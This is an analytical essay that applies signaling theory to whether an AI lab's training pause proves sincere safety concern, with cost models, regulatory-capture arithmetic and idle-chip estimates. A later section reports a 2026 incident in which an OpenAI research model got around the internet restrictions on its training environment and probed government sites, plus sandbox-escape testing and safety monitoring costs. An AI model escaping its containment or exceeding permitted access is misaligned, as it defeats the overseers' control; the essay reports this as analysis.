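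Two messages could still be credible, "below 30" and "above 30". The regulator would respond by setting rules at the middle of the reported range, 15 or 65. A lab whose model rates exactly 30 wants rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. Labs below 30 prefer 15 and labs above 30 prefer 65, so they have no reason to lie either. But if the lab wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, the regulator would do best to ignore its messages.

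A fairly suspicious regulator can therefore learn from a warning that a danger is more than trivial, but not much else, because a lab whose model rates 35 would use any words that a lab at 95 could. To stand out, the lab at 95 has to do something that the lab at 35 would not want to copy.

### Why expense alone is not enough

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered an employer who cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it makes nobody better at the job. The employer pays 2 to everyone who has enough education and 1 to everyone else.

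If the employer asks for 1.5 units of education, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to raise his wage by 1, so he wouldn't get it. A more productive worker would spend 0.75 for the same raise and come out 0.25 ahead, so the employer can tell them apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 would work, because below 1 both groups would get the education and above 2 neither would. Economists say a signal separates when only one kind of sender finds it worth sending, and pools when both kinds do.

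Spence's critical assumption was that education is less of a burden for better workers. If the burden were the same for everyone, better and worse workers would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing, however great the burden. So a lab can't prove its sincerity just by pointing to the billions it lost. The pause must also be less worthwhile for a cynical lab than for a sincere one.

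Education beyond the minimum is wasted in this example. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 costs each of the better workers another 0.4 and gives the employer no new information. Similarly, once a lab has convinced people, it has no reason to prolong a pause for credibility, though it may still need the time for safety work.

Spence also distinguished signals, which people can choose to change, from "indices", which they can't. Amodei's recorded worries about superintelligence in 2013 are now rather like an index, since Anthropic can't change them. A pause is a signal because any lab can choose to pause, so it is informative only if some labs would rather not pause.

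### Sinking costs and tying hands

Spence left reputation out because job seekers don't apply for work often enough to build a reputation for honesty. Governments and AI labs, however, make public promises all the time. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways a government can make a threat or promise believable. It can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by committing publicly, so that voters will punish it if it backs down.

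In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. He left open why the logic that prevents bluffing in the model does not hold in every real case.

A lab sinks costs when it leaves rented chips idle or loses a customer to a competitor with a newer model. It ties its hands when it promises not to restart until it has met a stated condition, because breaking the promise would embarrass it. A lab that means to keep its word loses little by making such a promise, but the promise works only if the embarrassment would be enough to deter the lab from breaking it. Anthropic has already loosened one commitment, according to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, accused the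 company of dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself. Anthropic evidently thought the change was worth the criticism.

Most of the cost of a pause comes from what Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls installment costs, a category that Fearon did not name. The sender will incur these costs in the future, whatever happens. A lab that announces a six-month pause has lost almost nothing on the first day, and its losses grow with each week of delay. But the lab could restart after two weeks. Quek points out that when the sender might stop incurring them, installment costs may need some form of hand-tying to be credible.

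Quek also describes reducible costs, which the sender pays up front and recovers by keeping its word. A lab could take on such a cost by depositing money with an outsider, who would return it only if the lab maintained its pause until it had met its safety conditions.

Quek tested whether people respond to these costs as the theory predicts by asking 1,707 American adults about a fictional country that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one type of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

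| Type of cost | Rating at no cost | Rating at low cost | Rating at high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

People found a low-cost threat more credible than a free one in only one of the four experiments, where the country could recover the cost by following through. Quek, following Fearon, suggests that a low-cost signal may show that the sender would not pay for a bigger one. Even high installment costs did not make a threat more credible than a free one by a statistically clear margin.

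If people judge labs the same way, a short partial pause might earn a lab no more trust than an essay. They may well not, since the survey asked online volunteers to judge an imaginary war. Real listeners may also be less responsive than the survey suggests. In Quek's earlier signalling-game experiments, receivers were equally likely to give in whether or not the sender had sunk costs.

### Claude before ChatGPT

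In October 2023, *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied these ideas to AI using Quek's four types of cost. In its examples, a lab or government can tie its hands by publicly committing to test its models, or sink costs by building testing facilities. Long-running checks on AI systems impose installment costs, and investment in models whose workings people can interpret is a reducible cost.

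CSET's main example of a company sending a costly signal was Anthropic's handling of its first Claude model. Anthropic had an early version in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, but did not release Claude until March 2023. CSET argued that by waiting for another company to release something similar, Anthropic showed it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to set off. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes this passage and reports that the CSET paper led to a confrontation between Altman and Helen Toner, a co-author who was then on OpenAI's board.

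On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that an early release could have pushed other companies to launch models without proper safety checks, according to NDTV. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that he also said Anthropic had lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

That lead turned out to be very valuable, but a signal is evidence only of what the sender was prepared to lose. In the summer of 2022, hardly anyone knew how popular a chatbot would become, and even OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a free "research preview". Anthropic may therefore have given up far more than it meant to. Outsiders also can't tell whether the early Claude was ready to sell.

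In Anthropic's favour, the public didn't know about the unreleased model in 2022, so delaying its release could not have brought the company much publicity at the time. Amodei's retelling in 2026 is much better advertising, but Anthropic is unlikely to have given up a product launch for a story it could tell four years later.

### A model of a pause

The conditions under which a pause separates sincere labs from cynical ones fit into a small model with three quantities, all measured in money:

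- G is what a lab gains if people believe that it paused for safety. It includes publicity, goodwill and easier recruitment, and it is the same for every lab.
- V is what a sincere lab thinks the added safety is worth. A cynical lab puts no value on it.
- C is what the lab loses by pausing instead of carrying on.

A cynical lab pauses if G is greater than C. A sincere lab also counts the safety gain, so it pauses if G + V is at least C. The pause therefore separates them when:

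G < C ≤ G + V

Suppose G is $2 billion and V is $6 billion.

| Cost of the pause (C) | Cynical lab's net result | Sincere lab's net result | Who pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | gains $1 billion | gains $7 billion | Both |
| $5 billion | loses $3 billion | gains $3 billion | Only the sincere lab |
| $9 billion | loses $7 billion | loses $1 billion | Neither |

An insincere lab would find a $1 billion pause worthwhile, but not a $5 billion one, so people who see a $5 billion pause can infer that the lab is sincere. Even a sincere lab would find a $9 billion pause too expensive, so refusing one would not show that it was lying about the danger.

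Spence's workers faced different costs for the same reward, while these labs face the same cost for different rewards, but the arithmetic is equivalent. The sincere lab values the added safety at $6 billion and the pause costs $5 billion, so it would come out ahead by pausing even if nobody noticed. If the pause cost $7 billion, the lab would do it only if it also expected some credit, but it would still be sincere.

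V measures the safety benefit of this particular pause, so even a lab that fears human extinction could put it at only $6 billion. If a lab valued avoiding a catastrophe at $600 billion and thought its pause would lower the chance of one by one percentage point, V would be $6 billion. If it expected competitors to build the same model anyway, the pause might lower the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point. V would then be $600 million, and the lab would not pause if doing so cost more than $2.6 billion. Amodei describes this position when he argues against slowing down alone.

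In the model, dismissing every pause would be self-defeating if everyone did it. If nobody ever believed a lab, G would be zero, and a lab whose only cynical motive was to win people's trust would have no reason to fake a costly pause. Any costly pause by such a lab would then be sincere, and the people dismissing it would be wrong.

### A failed run, a rich lab and a mistaken lab

The separating range is useful only if outsiders have a rough idea of C, and they can misjudge C badly when a training run has failed. They may think the lab gave up $5 billion when C was about zero, in which case a cynical lab gains the full $2 billion by calling the halt a safety pause. Money the lab had already spent on the run doesn't count towards C, because it would be gone whether the lab stopped or continued.

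A lab could also avoid the cost of a pause by not really stopping. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without taking the action that goes with it. A pause announcement is very fakeable if nobody outside the lab can check whether its chips are idle, so the model applies only to halts that outsiders have some way to confirm.

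A pause can be weaker evidence when it comes from a very rich lab, because the rewards of trust tend to grow with the company. If greater trust raised the value of a $1.5 trillion lab by 1%, G would be $15 billion, and a cynical lab would pay $5 billion for it. A lab worth $50 billion would gain only $500 million from the same 1% rise, so a $5 billion pause would be much better evidence coming from the smaller lab, if the lab survived. Losing $5 billion would also barely hurt the richer lab, since it's a third of 1% of its value. But that alone doesn't make the pause worth faking, because a rich company that cares about profit still won't spend $5 billion to gain $2 billion.

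A rich company's chief executive might also spend $5 billion of shareholders' money on looking responsible because they enjoy that reputation, whatever the return. Lost time may be more revealing than lost money. Spence counted time among the costs of a signal, and a lab that falls six months behind its competitors can't simply buy those months back, although more chips would help it catch up.

A lab can also be sincere and wrong. V depends on how dangerous the lab thinks its model is, so a faulty safety test could lead it to give up $5 billion for nothing. People have sold their houses because they expected the world to end on a particular date, and the sales were good evidence that they believed it but almost no evidence that it was true. OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was a much milder mistake, but withholding the model could not have shown that the fears were justified, however much money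 the company lost by doing so.

A lab's belief that its model is dangerous is some evidence that it is, because the lab's staff have seen tests that outsiders have not. But suppose five labs build equally dangerous models and each misjudges the danger by a different amount. The lab that pauses will probably be the one with the highest estimate. Its competitors' decisions to continue are evidence that the danger is lower, though weaker evidence than they seem, since the competitors may have continued for the money. Anyone deciding how dangerous the model is would still need to examine the test results.

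### Motives worth more than the cost

The most serious objection to treating a halt as proof of sincerity is that its cost rules out only motives worth less than that cost. A $5 billion pause makes no financial sense as a way to get $2 billion of publicity, but it could make sense if it stopped a walkout by researchers whose departure would cost the lab $8 billion, or secured a law worth $10 billion. Motives also add up. A lab might pause because it expects $2 billion from publicity, $1 billion from keeping staff and $3 billion from better relations with the government, though none of these would justify the expense alone.

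This objection is correct, and it means that no sum of money proves sincerity in general. But someone who dismisses a $5 billion halt as cynical still has to name a motive, or a set of motives, that the lab could reasonably have expected to be worth more than $5 billion. A desire for attention is enough to explain an essay, but not the halt.

A stronger version of the objection is that the two kinds of lab do not gain equally from trust. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them. They conclude that sunk costs are a poor way to do this. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm, because it plans to dominate them later, so it will accept any loss that a restrained state would accept.

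The same thing can happen with labs. Suppose trust brings lighter oversight, and a cynical lab values that at $10 billion because it intends to take risks that closer oversight would prevent. The sincere lab still gains $2 billion from trust and $6 billion from safety, so it would accept a pause costing at most $8 billion. A pause would have to cost at least $10 billion to deter the cynical lab, which is more than the sincere lab would accept, so observers could not distinguish the two by the length of a pause.

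Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, because new people take charge or because the same people gain much more power. A halt in 2026 is evidence about the people who ran the lab then. A bet that loses money at 2026 prices may also look trivial to a company that later expects to earn far more from AI.

Their argument is weaker for labs than for states in one respect. The sacrifices they describe do not set back an aggressive state's own AI programme, so it can make them and still dominate everyone later. A lab that halts training, however, delays the models it hopes to win with. If the race is close, that delay hurts a lab bent on winning more than one that would be content to come second, and Spence's argument depends on this difference. But a lab that is a year ahead could stop for six weeks and lose very little, whatever it was planning.

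## When the prospect of favourable rules would pay a cynical lab to pause

A cynical lab would spend $5 billion on a pause that secured it a law worth $10 billion. But a pause can at most make the law more likely, so the lab would have to accept a certain loss for only a chance at the gain.

To work out when that gamble pays, the model of a pause needs two more quantities besides G (what the lab gains if people believe it), V (what a sincere lab thinks the added safety is worth) and C (what the pause costs):

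- R is the value of the rule to the lab, meaning its regulatory rent minus its own cost of complying.
- q is the number of percentage points by which the pause raises the chance that the rule becomes law.

A cynical lab now pauses if:

G + qR ≥ C

Suppose again that G is $2 billion and C is $5 billion, and that R is $40 billion. Goodwill and publicity leave the cynical lab $3 billion short, which is 7.5% of R. The break-even q is therefore 7.5 percentage points, so the lab would just recover its costs if the pause raised the law's chance of passing from 20% to 27.5%.

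If the pause adds 10 points instead, qR is $4 billion, and a cynical lab would accept any cost up to $6 billion. A sincere lab benefits from the law too, so it would accept a cost of up to $12 billion if V is $6 billion. The range of costs that separates sincere labs from cynical ones therefore moves from $2–8 billion to $6–12 billion. A $5 billion pause would be convincing with no law in prospect but not with one, and people who don't know q and R can't tell where the range begins.

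### What the rule would have to do

An R of $40 billion is not absurd, since it is less than 3% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes that before its listing Anthropic was boasting of a $30 trillion "total addressable market", meaning all the sales it might in theory compete for. Companies tend to estimate such figures generously, but a rule that won Anthropic an extra thousandth of that market would bring it $30 billion in revenue.

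Most safety rules would be worth far less to a large lab. The paperwork rule that closed five small labs would bring it at most $350 million a year after compliance costs, or $3.5 billion over ten years. Faking a pause to get that rule would pay off only if the pause raised the rule's chance of being adopted by at least 86 percentage points.

R can also be negative. A limit on how fast labs may train more capable models restricts the leading lab first and may not affect a lab a year behind. If such a rule cost the leader $10 billion and protected $5 billion of its profit, R would be minus $5 billion, and a pause that made the rule more likely would leave the leader financially worse off than one that didn't.

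A pause could make a later rule harsher for the lab that paused. *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Maxwell) argues that a firm that greatly restrains itself reveals that it can do so at low cost, and so risks strict enforcement if a law passes. By behaving like the rest of its industry, the firm could have kept its chance of lenient treatment. Similarly, if a lab stops training for three months and survives, regulators can reasonably argue that it could survive a mandatory pause of the same length.

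Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as wanting any federal law mainly to set minimum requirements that states could exceed, and as opposing any weakening of the companies' liability for harm. A lab that cared only about R would prefer a federal law that states could not exceed and that protected it from lawsuits.

### A long pause gives away the lead

A lab that pauses for a long time loses the lead it hoped the rule would protect. Suppose a lab is 12 months ahead of its rivals. Each month of pause costs it $1 billion and shortens its lead by a month, because the rivals keep working at full speed. The rule is worth $40 billion to the lab if it still has its whole lead when the rule takes effect, and proportionately less if the lead has shrunk.

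A five-month pause costs this lab $5 billion and leaves it 7 months ahead. R falls to about $23 billion, so the break-even q rises from 7.5 points to 13. After nine months R is down to $10 billion, and the pause would have to raise the law's chance of passing by 70 points to break even. By the tenth month the pause would lose money even if it raised that chance from zero to 100%.

The straight-line decline is a guess, and how fast R falls depends on the rule. A rule that limited how quickly anyone could improve would tend to keep the labs in the same order, so a lab that had slipped to second place would be stuck there. A licensing rule that shut out newcomers would still be worth a good deal to the lab in second place, though that lab would have to share the market with whoever had overtaken it.

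### Rivals collect without paying

The other leading labs would benefit from most of these rules whether or not they had paused. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. If one of them had stopped training to support the request, the other two would have benefited from any resulting limits while continuing to train.

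Suppose four labs would each gain $40 billion from a rule, and a pause by any one of them would raise the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. That increase would be worth $4 billion to each lab, or $16 billion in total. If the pause cost $9 billion, the group would gain, but the lab that paused would get back only $6 billion, including its $2 billion of goodwill, so each lab would want another to pause instead.

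Economists have found the same free-rider problem in the opposite case, where firms restrain themselves to prevent a rule. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2014) describes preventing regulation as a public good for the industry. *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat* (Suijs and Wielhouwer, 2019) suggests that free-riding may be an important reason self-regulation fails, but also finds that in many cases firms can deter a rule only if some of them do more than others. Free-riding makes a lone sacrifice less likely, but one firm may still make it if it has much more at stake than the rest.

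The leading AI lab would probably gain the most from a rule that kept every lab in its current position. Karpf writes that Anthropic is currently winning the race, so that lab might be Anthropic. But Anthropic also has the most to lose by pausing while it waits for the rule.

If all the leading labs paused together, none would lose ground to the others and none could free-ride, so each lab's C might be quite small while R stayed intact. A cynical lab should like this kind of pause best. Outsiders should therefore treat a joint pause by four labs as weaker evidence of good motives than a pause by one lab alone, even though the joint pause would probably do more for safety.

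### Whether a pause makes a law more likely

q is the amount a pause adds to the chance that the law passes, not the chance itself. If the law is already 90% likely to pass, a pause can add at most 10 percentage points, and it may add nothing if the law is hopeless. A pause is most useful to a lobbyist when the vote is close and legislators are paying attention to the labs.

Washington in late 2026 met only part of that description. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that members of the new Congress had expressed an appetite for heavy-handed AI regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that preferred a light touch. If a pause raised the chance that Congress passed a bill by 20 points, and the bill then had a 30% chance of getting past the president,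 q would be only 6 points, which is not enough to justify the $5 billion pause.

Many officials were also tired of hearing from the labs. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that people in government had come to see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability". In September, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had set off new calls for reform, and Sacks suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Someone who suspects that a researcher's resignation was staged is unlikely to take a pause at face value. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay and his legislative proposals together in November, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside the company.

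A pause might even make a law less likely. In two television interviews in September, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said that the companies had a corporate responsibility to make AI safe (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). A lab that stopped on its own would be doing what Johnson asked, and he could point to it as proof that Congress needn't act.

A good deal of theory supports this worry. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998), firms restrain themselves so that consumers won't find it worthwhile to organise and demand a law. *A Rent-Seeking Model of Voluntary Overcompliance* describes a polluter that makes a small concession in advance, which leaves an environmental group with less to fight for, so the group lobbies less.

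Experiments suggest that voluntary action by companies reduces support for strict rules, at least for recycling. Malhotra and two colleagues (2019) asked environmental activists, officials and ordinary citizens about strict rules such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then asked again after describing voluntary steps that companies might take. In simulations based on the answers, supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when every company took a weak step and 4% when every company took a strong one. The number of companies taking part mattered more than how much each one did.

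By that measure, one lab's pause would reduce support for a law only slightly, but a joint pause could reduce it a lot. A joint pause meant to win favourable rules might therefore make them less likely, which would suit a cynical lab that wanted to avoid regulation altogether. But the comparison with recycled plastic is imperfect, because a lab that stops training may persuade legislators that AI is more dangerous than they had thought, whereas a company that improves its packaging doesn't make anyone more afraid of packaging. The two effects work against each other, and there isn't good evidence on which is larger.

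### Firms that exceed a standard to invite a stricter one

*A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008), an environmental economics paper, is the closest formal treatment of a pause meant to bring about a law. It examines why a firm would adopt a cleaner, costlier technology before any law required it and then lobby for such a law.

In his model, two firms can use a dirty technology or a clean one. The clean one costs more, but it costs the first firm less than the second. The government wants to require the clean technology only if it is fairly cheap. It doesn't know the cost, and it is pessimistic enough to do nothing unless it learns more. The first firm would profit from the requirement in either case, because its rival would suffer more. It would therefore say the technology was cheap whether or not that was true, so the government ignores its claim.

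The first firm can still communicate by adopting the clean technology early and accepting lower profits for a while. This costs it less if the technology really is cheap. What happens next depends on how much the firm cares about profits after the law compared with profits before it:

- If later profits count for little, the firm never moves early.
- If they count for a moderate amount, the firm moves early only when the technology is cheap. The government sees this and rightly passes the law.
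- If they count for a lot, the firm is tempted to move early even when the technology is expensive, to trick the government into a law that will hurt its rival.

One of Denicolò's examples resembles the worry about AI start-ups. A monopolist faces a newcomer that will enter the market unless the law makes entry unprofitable. With his numbers, the monopolist moves early when the technology is cheap if later profits count for more than 0.73 times as much as current ones. It is tempted to move early when the technology is expensive, to make it look cheap, only if later profits count for more than 3.71 times as much. AI labs may well be above a threshold like that, since their investors are paying mostly for profits they expect years from now.

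In the equilibrium Denicolò finds most reasonable, a government that knows the firm may be faking still responds to early moves with a law some of the time, just often enough that a faker breaks even, and some firms still fake. For example, if the government starts out 20% confident that the technology is cheap and needs to be 50% confident before it will act, a firm facing an expensive technology moves early a quarter of the time. Half of all early moves are then genuine, and the government sometimes passes a law it would have rejected if it had known the technology was expensive.

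For the $5 billion pause, this means letting the pause raise the law's chance of passing by no more than 7.5 points. A cynical lab would then gain nothing by pausing, while a sincere lab would still come out $6 billion ahead. Legislators don't decide by lottery, but they can get a similar result by giving a pause little weight and basing the law on evidence that a lab can't produce just by stopping, such as outside tests of its models. They could also remove from the bill the parts that shut out competitors, which would lower R without making anybody less safe.

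Denicolò also points out that an early move is harder to justify if the firm can't reverse it. A lab can reverse a pause at any time, so faking one may cost less than the planned total suggests. Suppose a lab plans to stop for five months at $1 billion a month, but expects an 80% chance of learning after two months that the bill has failed, in which case it would restart at once. Its expected cost is then $2.6 billion instead of $5 billion. If it kept its $2 billion of goodwill, the pause would need to raise the bill's chances by only 1.5 percentage points. It would probably lose some of that goodwill, since restarting the day after a bill fails would look terrible.

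Denicolò's model also fits AI imperfectly because its government knows how much harm the dirty technology does and is unsure only about the cost of the clean one. With AI, the harm is the larger unknown. A pause shows that one lab can afford to stop, which is useful to know before setting limits on the pace of AI development. It reveals less about how dangerous AI models are, and very little about whether a smaller lab could afford to stop too.

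Urpelainen's *Frontrunners and Laggards* also describes companies that act early to bring about rules that raise barriers to entry, but the public can still benefit because the regulator gets a better estimate of what compliance costs. One of Denicolò's examples is the oil company Arco, which had developed a cleaner gasoline and in the early 1990s supported strict Californian fuel rules that the industry's association opposed. A study he cites found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards.

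DuPont had mixed motives when it stopped making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains that DuPont was the world's largest producer but made little money from the two main types. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much, provided that governments restricted the originals. DuPont came out in favour of international limits in 1986, and in March 1988, within a week of a scientific report of unexpectedly large ozone losses, it announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely. A company official testified that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week, but DuPont had understood the commercial case for two years. The science seems to have mattered too. On March 4, according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, the company's chairman was still telling senators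 that the evidence did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. The ban helped protect the ozone layer and gave DuPont a more profitable market, though DuPont had to share it with other large producers and Congress taxed some of the windfall. As a DuPont manager put it in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". An AI lab that pauses is in a much weaker position, because it is holding back its most promising product and has no substitute to sell.

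### When faking would pay

The table gives the break-even q for different lengths of pause and sizes of lead. As before, it assumes that a month of pause costs $1 billion, goodwill is worth $2 billion, and the rule is worth $40 billion to a lab that still has its whole lead.

| Length of pause | Lab 6 months ahead | Lab 12 months ahead | Lab 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Goodwill alone covers the cost | Goodwill alone covers the cost | Goodwill alone covers the cost |
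| 3 months | 5 points | 3 points | 3 points |
| 5 months | 45 points | 13 points | 9 points |
| 9 months | Never pays | 70 points | 28 points |

A cynical three-month pause would be worthwhile for any of these labs if it even slightly improved the bill's chances of passing. A five-month pause would make sense for a lab with a long lead if Congress was closely divided, but hardly ever for a lab only six months ahead. A nine-month pause would have to improve the bill's chances greatly to be worthwhile, even for the lab with a two-year lead, and few legislators would change their votes because of one company's decision. If the president was likely to veto the bill, or if the bill would hurt the leader most, publicity would be a cynical lab's only reason to pause.

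Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks falls near the top of the table. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay and the call for legislation as parts of the same announcement, so the company evidently hoped that the two would be read together. At the example's prices, the delay would cost $1.5 billion, which goodwill alone would cover. If it cost twice as much, an extra 2.5 percentage points on the chance of a law worth $40 billion to the company would cover what goodwill didn't. The length of the delay therefore can't rule out that the company was seeking a regulatory moat, though the content of the proposed law might.

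All of these figures are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. R depends on which competitors a rule would hold back and how much they would otherwise have earned, including companies that don't exist yet. G is hard to separate from everything else that affects a lab's reputation. Nobody knows how quickly a lead disappears during a pause, because no leading lab has paused long enough to find out. The value of q is the most uncertain, because people disagree even about whether it is above zero. The labs' leaders also have to guess at these numbers, and one who overestimated his influence in Washington might fake a pause that would not pay.

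## How much of a pause's cost outsiders can see

A lab can't win much trust with an expensive pause if nobody else can tell that it was expensive. The labs have described the cost of slowing down in very general terms. Altman said in September 2026 that a shift towards safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). OpenAI has written that its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Readers can't tell from either statement whether the cost is nearer $50 million or $5 billion.

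The cost has several parts, and some are much easier to see than others.

| Part of the cost | Who can see it | What outsiders can easily get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Idle or redirected chips | The lab, its cloud provider and any auditor it lets in | Whether the chips stood idle or did other work |
| A delayed model | The lab's staff, and customers if the lab had announced a date | When the model would otherwise have come out |
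| Lost customers | The lab at once, others months later | Whether the customers left because of the pause |
| Departing staff | Anyone who follows resignations | Why they left, and who decided not to join |
| A lower valuation | Anyone, if the shares trade publicly | Which piece of news moved the price |
| Lost position against competitors | Nobody directly | Where the lab would have stood without the pause |

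The parts of a pause's cost overlap. A fall in a lab's market value already reflects investors' estimate of the other losses, so adding it to the lost sales would count the same loss twice.

Staff costs, for example, are visible but hard to price. Liu (刘) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work. Even at $1 million a year each, they would cost the company only $12.5 million a month. The larger loss is whatever they would have built otherwise, which doesn't appear in any accounts.

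### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On September 25, OpenAI announced that it had paused work after one of its research models got around the internet restrictions on its training environment on September 20. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that this was the company's second pause in three months. OpenAI told him that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

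The pause covered training, evaluations and any use of OpenAI's most capable models with tools (programs that a model can operate, such as a web browser), according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). That is broader than the August pause, which covered one stage of training. But Liu reports that ChatGPT and the service that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models ran as normal, so customers had no way to notice the pause.

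Outsiders had no way to notice the restart either. OpenAI announced on October 23 that it had resumed training on October 1, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that internal use of the models restarted the same day. The pause therefore lasted six days from when OpenAI announced it, or eleven if OpenAI stopped everything on the day of the escape. Anyone who assumed until October 23 that training was still paused would have thought the pause lasted four weeks.

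Outsiders could confirm some of the security work. OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, when it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Brotli's developers then released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but Reuters reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

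This is decent evidence that the danger was real and that OpenAI worked on it, but it shows almost nothing about what the pause cost, because a lab could do the same security work while its training continued. The press coverage gives the timing of the response to the escape to the minute, but no figures for how many chips stood idle or how long any product was delayed.

### The price of two idle weeks

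Idle hardware is the part of a pause's cost that outsiders can estimate most easily. Nvidia's chief executive told CNBC in 2024 that a Blackwell AI chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Large cloud companies generally spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that two or three years would be more realistic, because newer chips quickly make old ones uncompetitive.

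At $35,000 and a life of five years, or 260 weeks, two weeks of a chip's life are worth:

$35,000 ÷ 260 × 2 ≈ $269

This leaves out the building, the network and the electricity. A rental price includes them, along with the owner's profit. If a lab rents each chip for $3 an hour, two weeks cost:

$3 × 24 × 14 = $1,008

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many chips it left idle. The table assumes 100,000, enough for a large training run, and compares the cost of idling them with OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion.

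| How the lab pays for a chip | Two weeks, one chip | Two weeks, 100,000 chips | Share of the quarter's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys it for $35,000, lasts five years | $269 | $27 million | 0.4% |
| Buys it for $35,000, lasts two years | $673 | $67 million | 1.0% |
| Rents it for $3 an hour | $1,008 | $101 million | 1.5% |

Prices have probably changed since 2024, but the result changes in proportion to them. Half a million rented chips would cost about $500 million, or 7.5% of the quarter's revenue, which is a large sum but well below the $5 billion pause in the earlier examples. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so renting 100,000 idle chips for two weeks would cost it 0.6% of a quarter's revenue.

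On the same assumptions, the six to eleven days of the September pause would have cost OpenAI $43 million to $79 million in rent. It may have lost more by abandoning a run. TechSpot reports that OpenAI would not resume training the model involved in the escape and planned a fresh run with more work on alignment. If the old run had already used 100,000 chips for three weeks, repeating that work would cost about $150 million. Abandoning the run might have cost nothing if it was already going badly, but outsiders can't tell whether it was.

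OpenAI's permanent safety measures may cost more than a pause. At the rate reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, monitoring 100,000 busy chips takes another 20,000. Renting those 20,000 for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $526 million, five times as much as leaving all 100,000 idle for two weeks. A pause gets more press coverage, but a lab that wanted to show it was spending money on safety might do better to publish its monitoring bill.

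Future pauses could leave far more hardware idle. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. If that were spread evenly over ten years, two weeks of computing would cost about $3 billion, though some of the chips would keep serving customers even if training stopped.

### Chips that earn money during a pause

Even $101 million could overstate the cost of a two-week pause, because a lab that stops training can usually use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and labs are short of chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes the capacity Anthropic has contracted for from the capacity that is powered and online, and describes limits on customers' usage as one result of a shortfall.

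Suppose the lab can sell a chip's work to customers for $5 an hour. If it moves all 100,000 chips from training to serving customers for two weeks, it takes in $168 million. It owes the $101 million in rent either way. The pause therefore improves that quarter's accounts, and an investor who looked only at revenue might conclude that the lab had done very well in those two weeks.

A lab probably couldn't redeploy every chip that quickly, because some customers would need time to increase their usage and engineers might need part of the hardware for security tests. The advantage also fades as a pause gets longer, because customers will eventually want a better model as well as faster access to the old one. But a short halt in training at a lab with more demand than it can serve could easily cost nothing in the quarter it happens.

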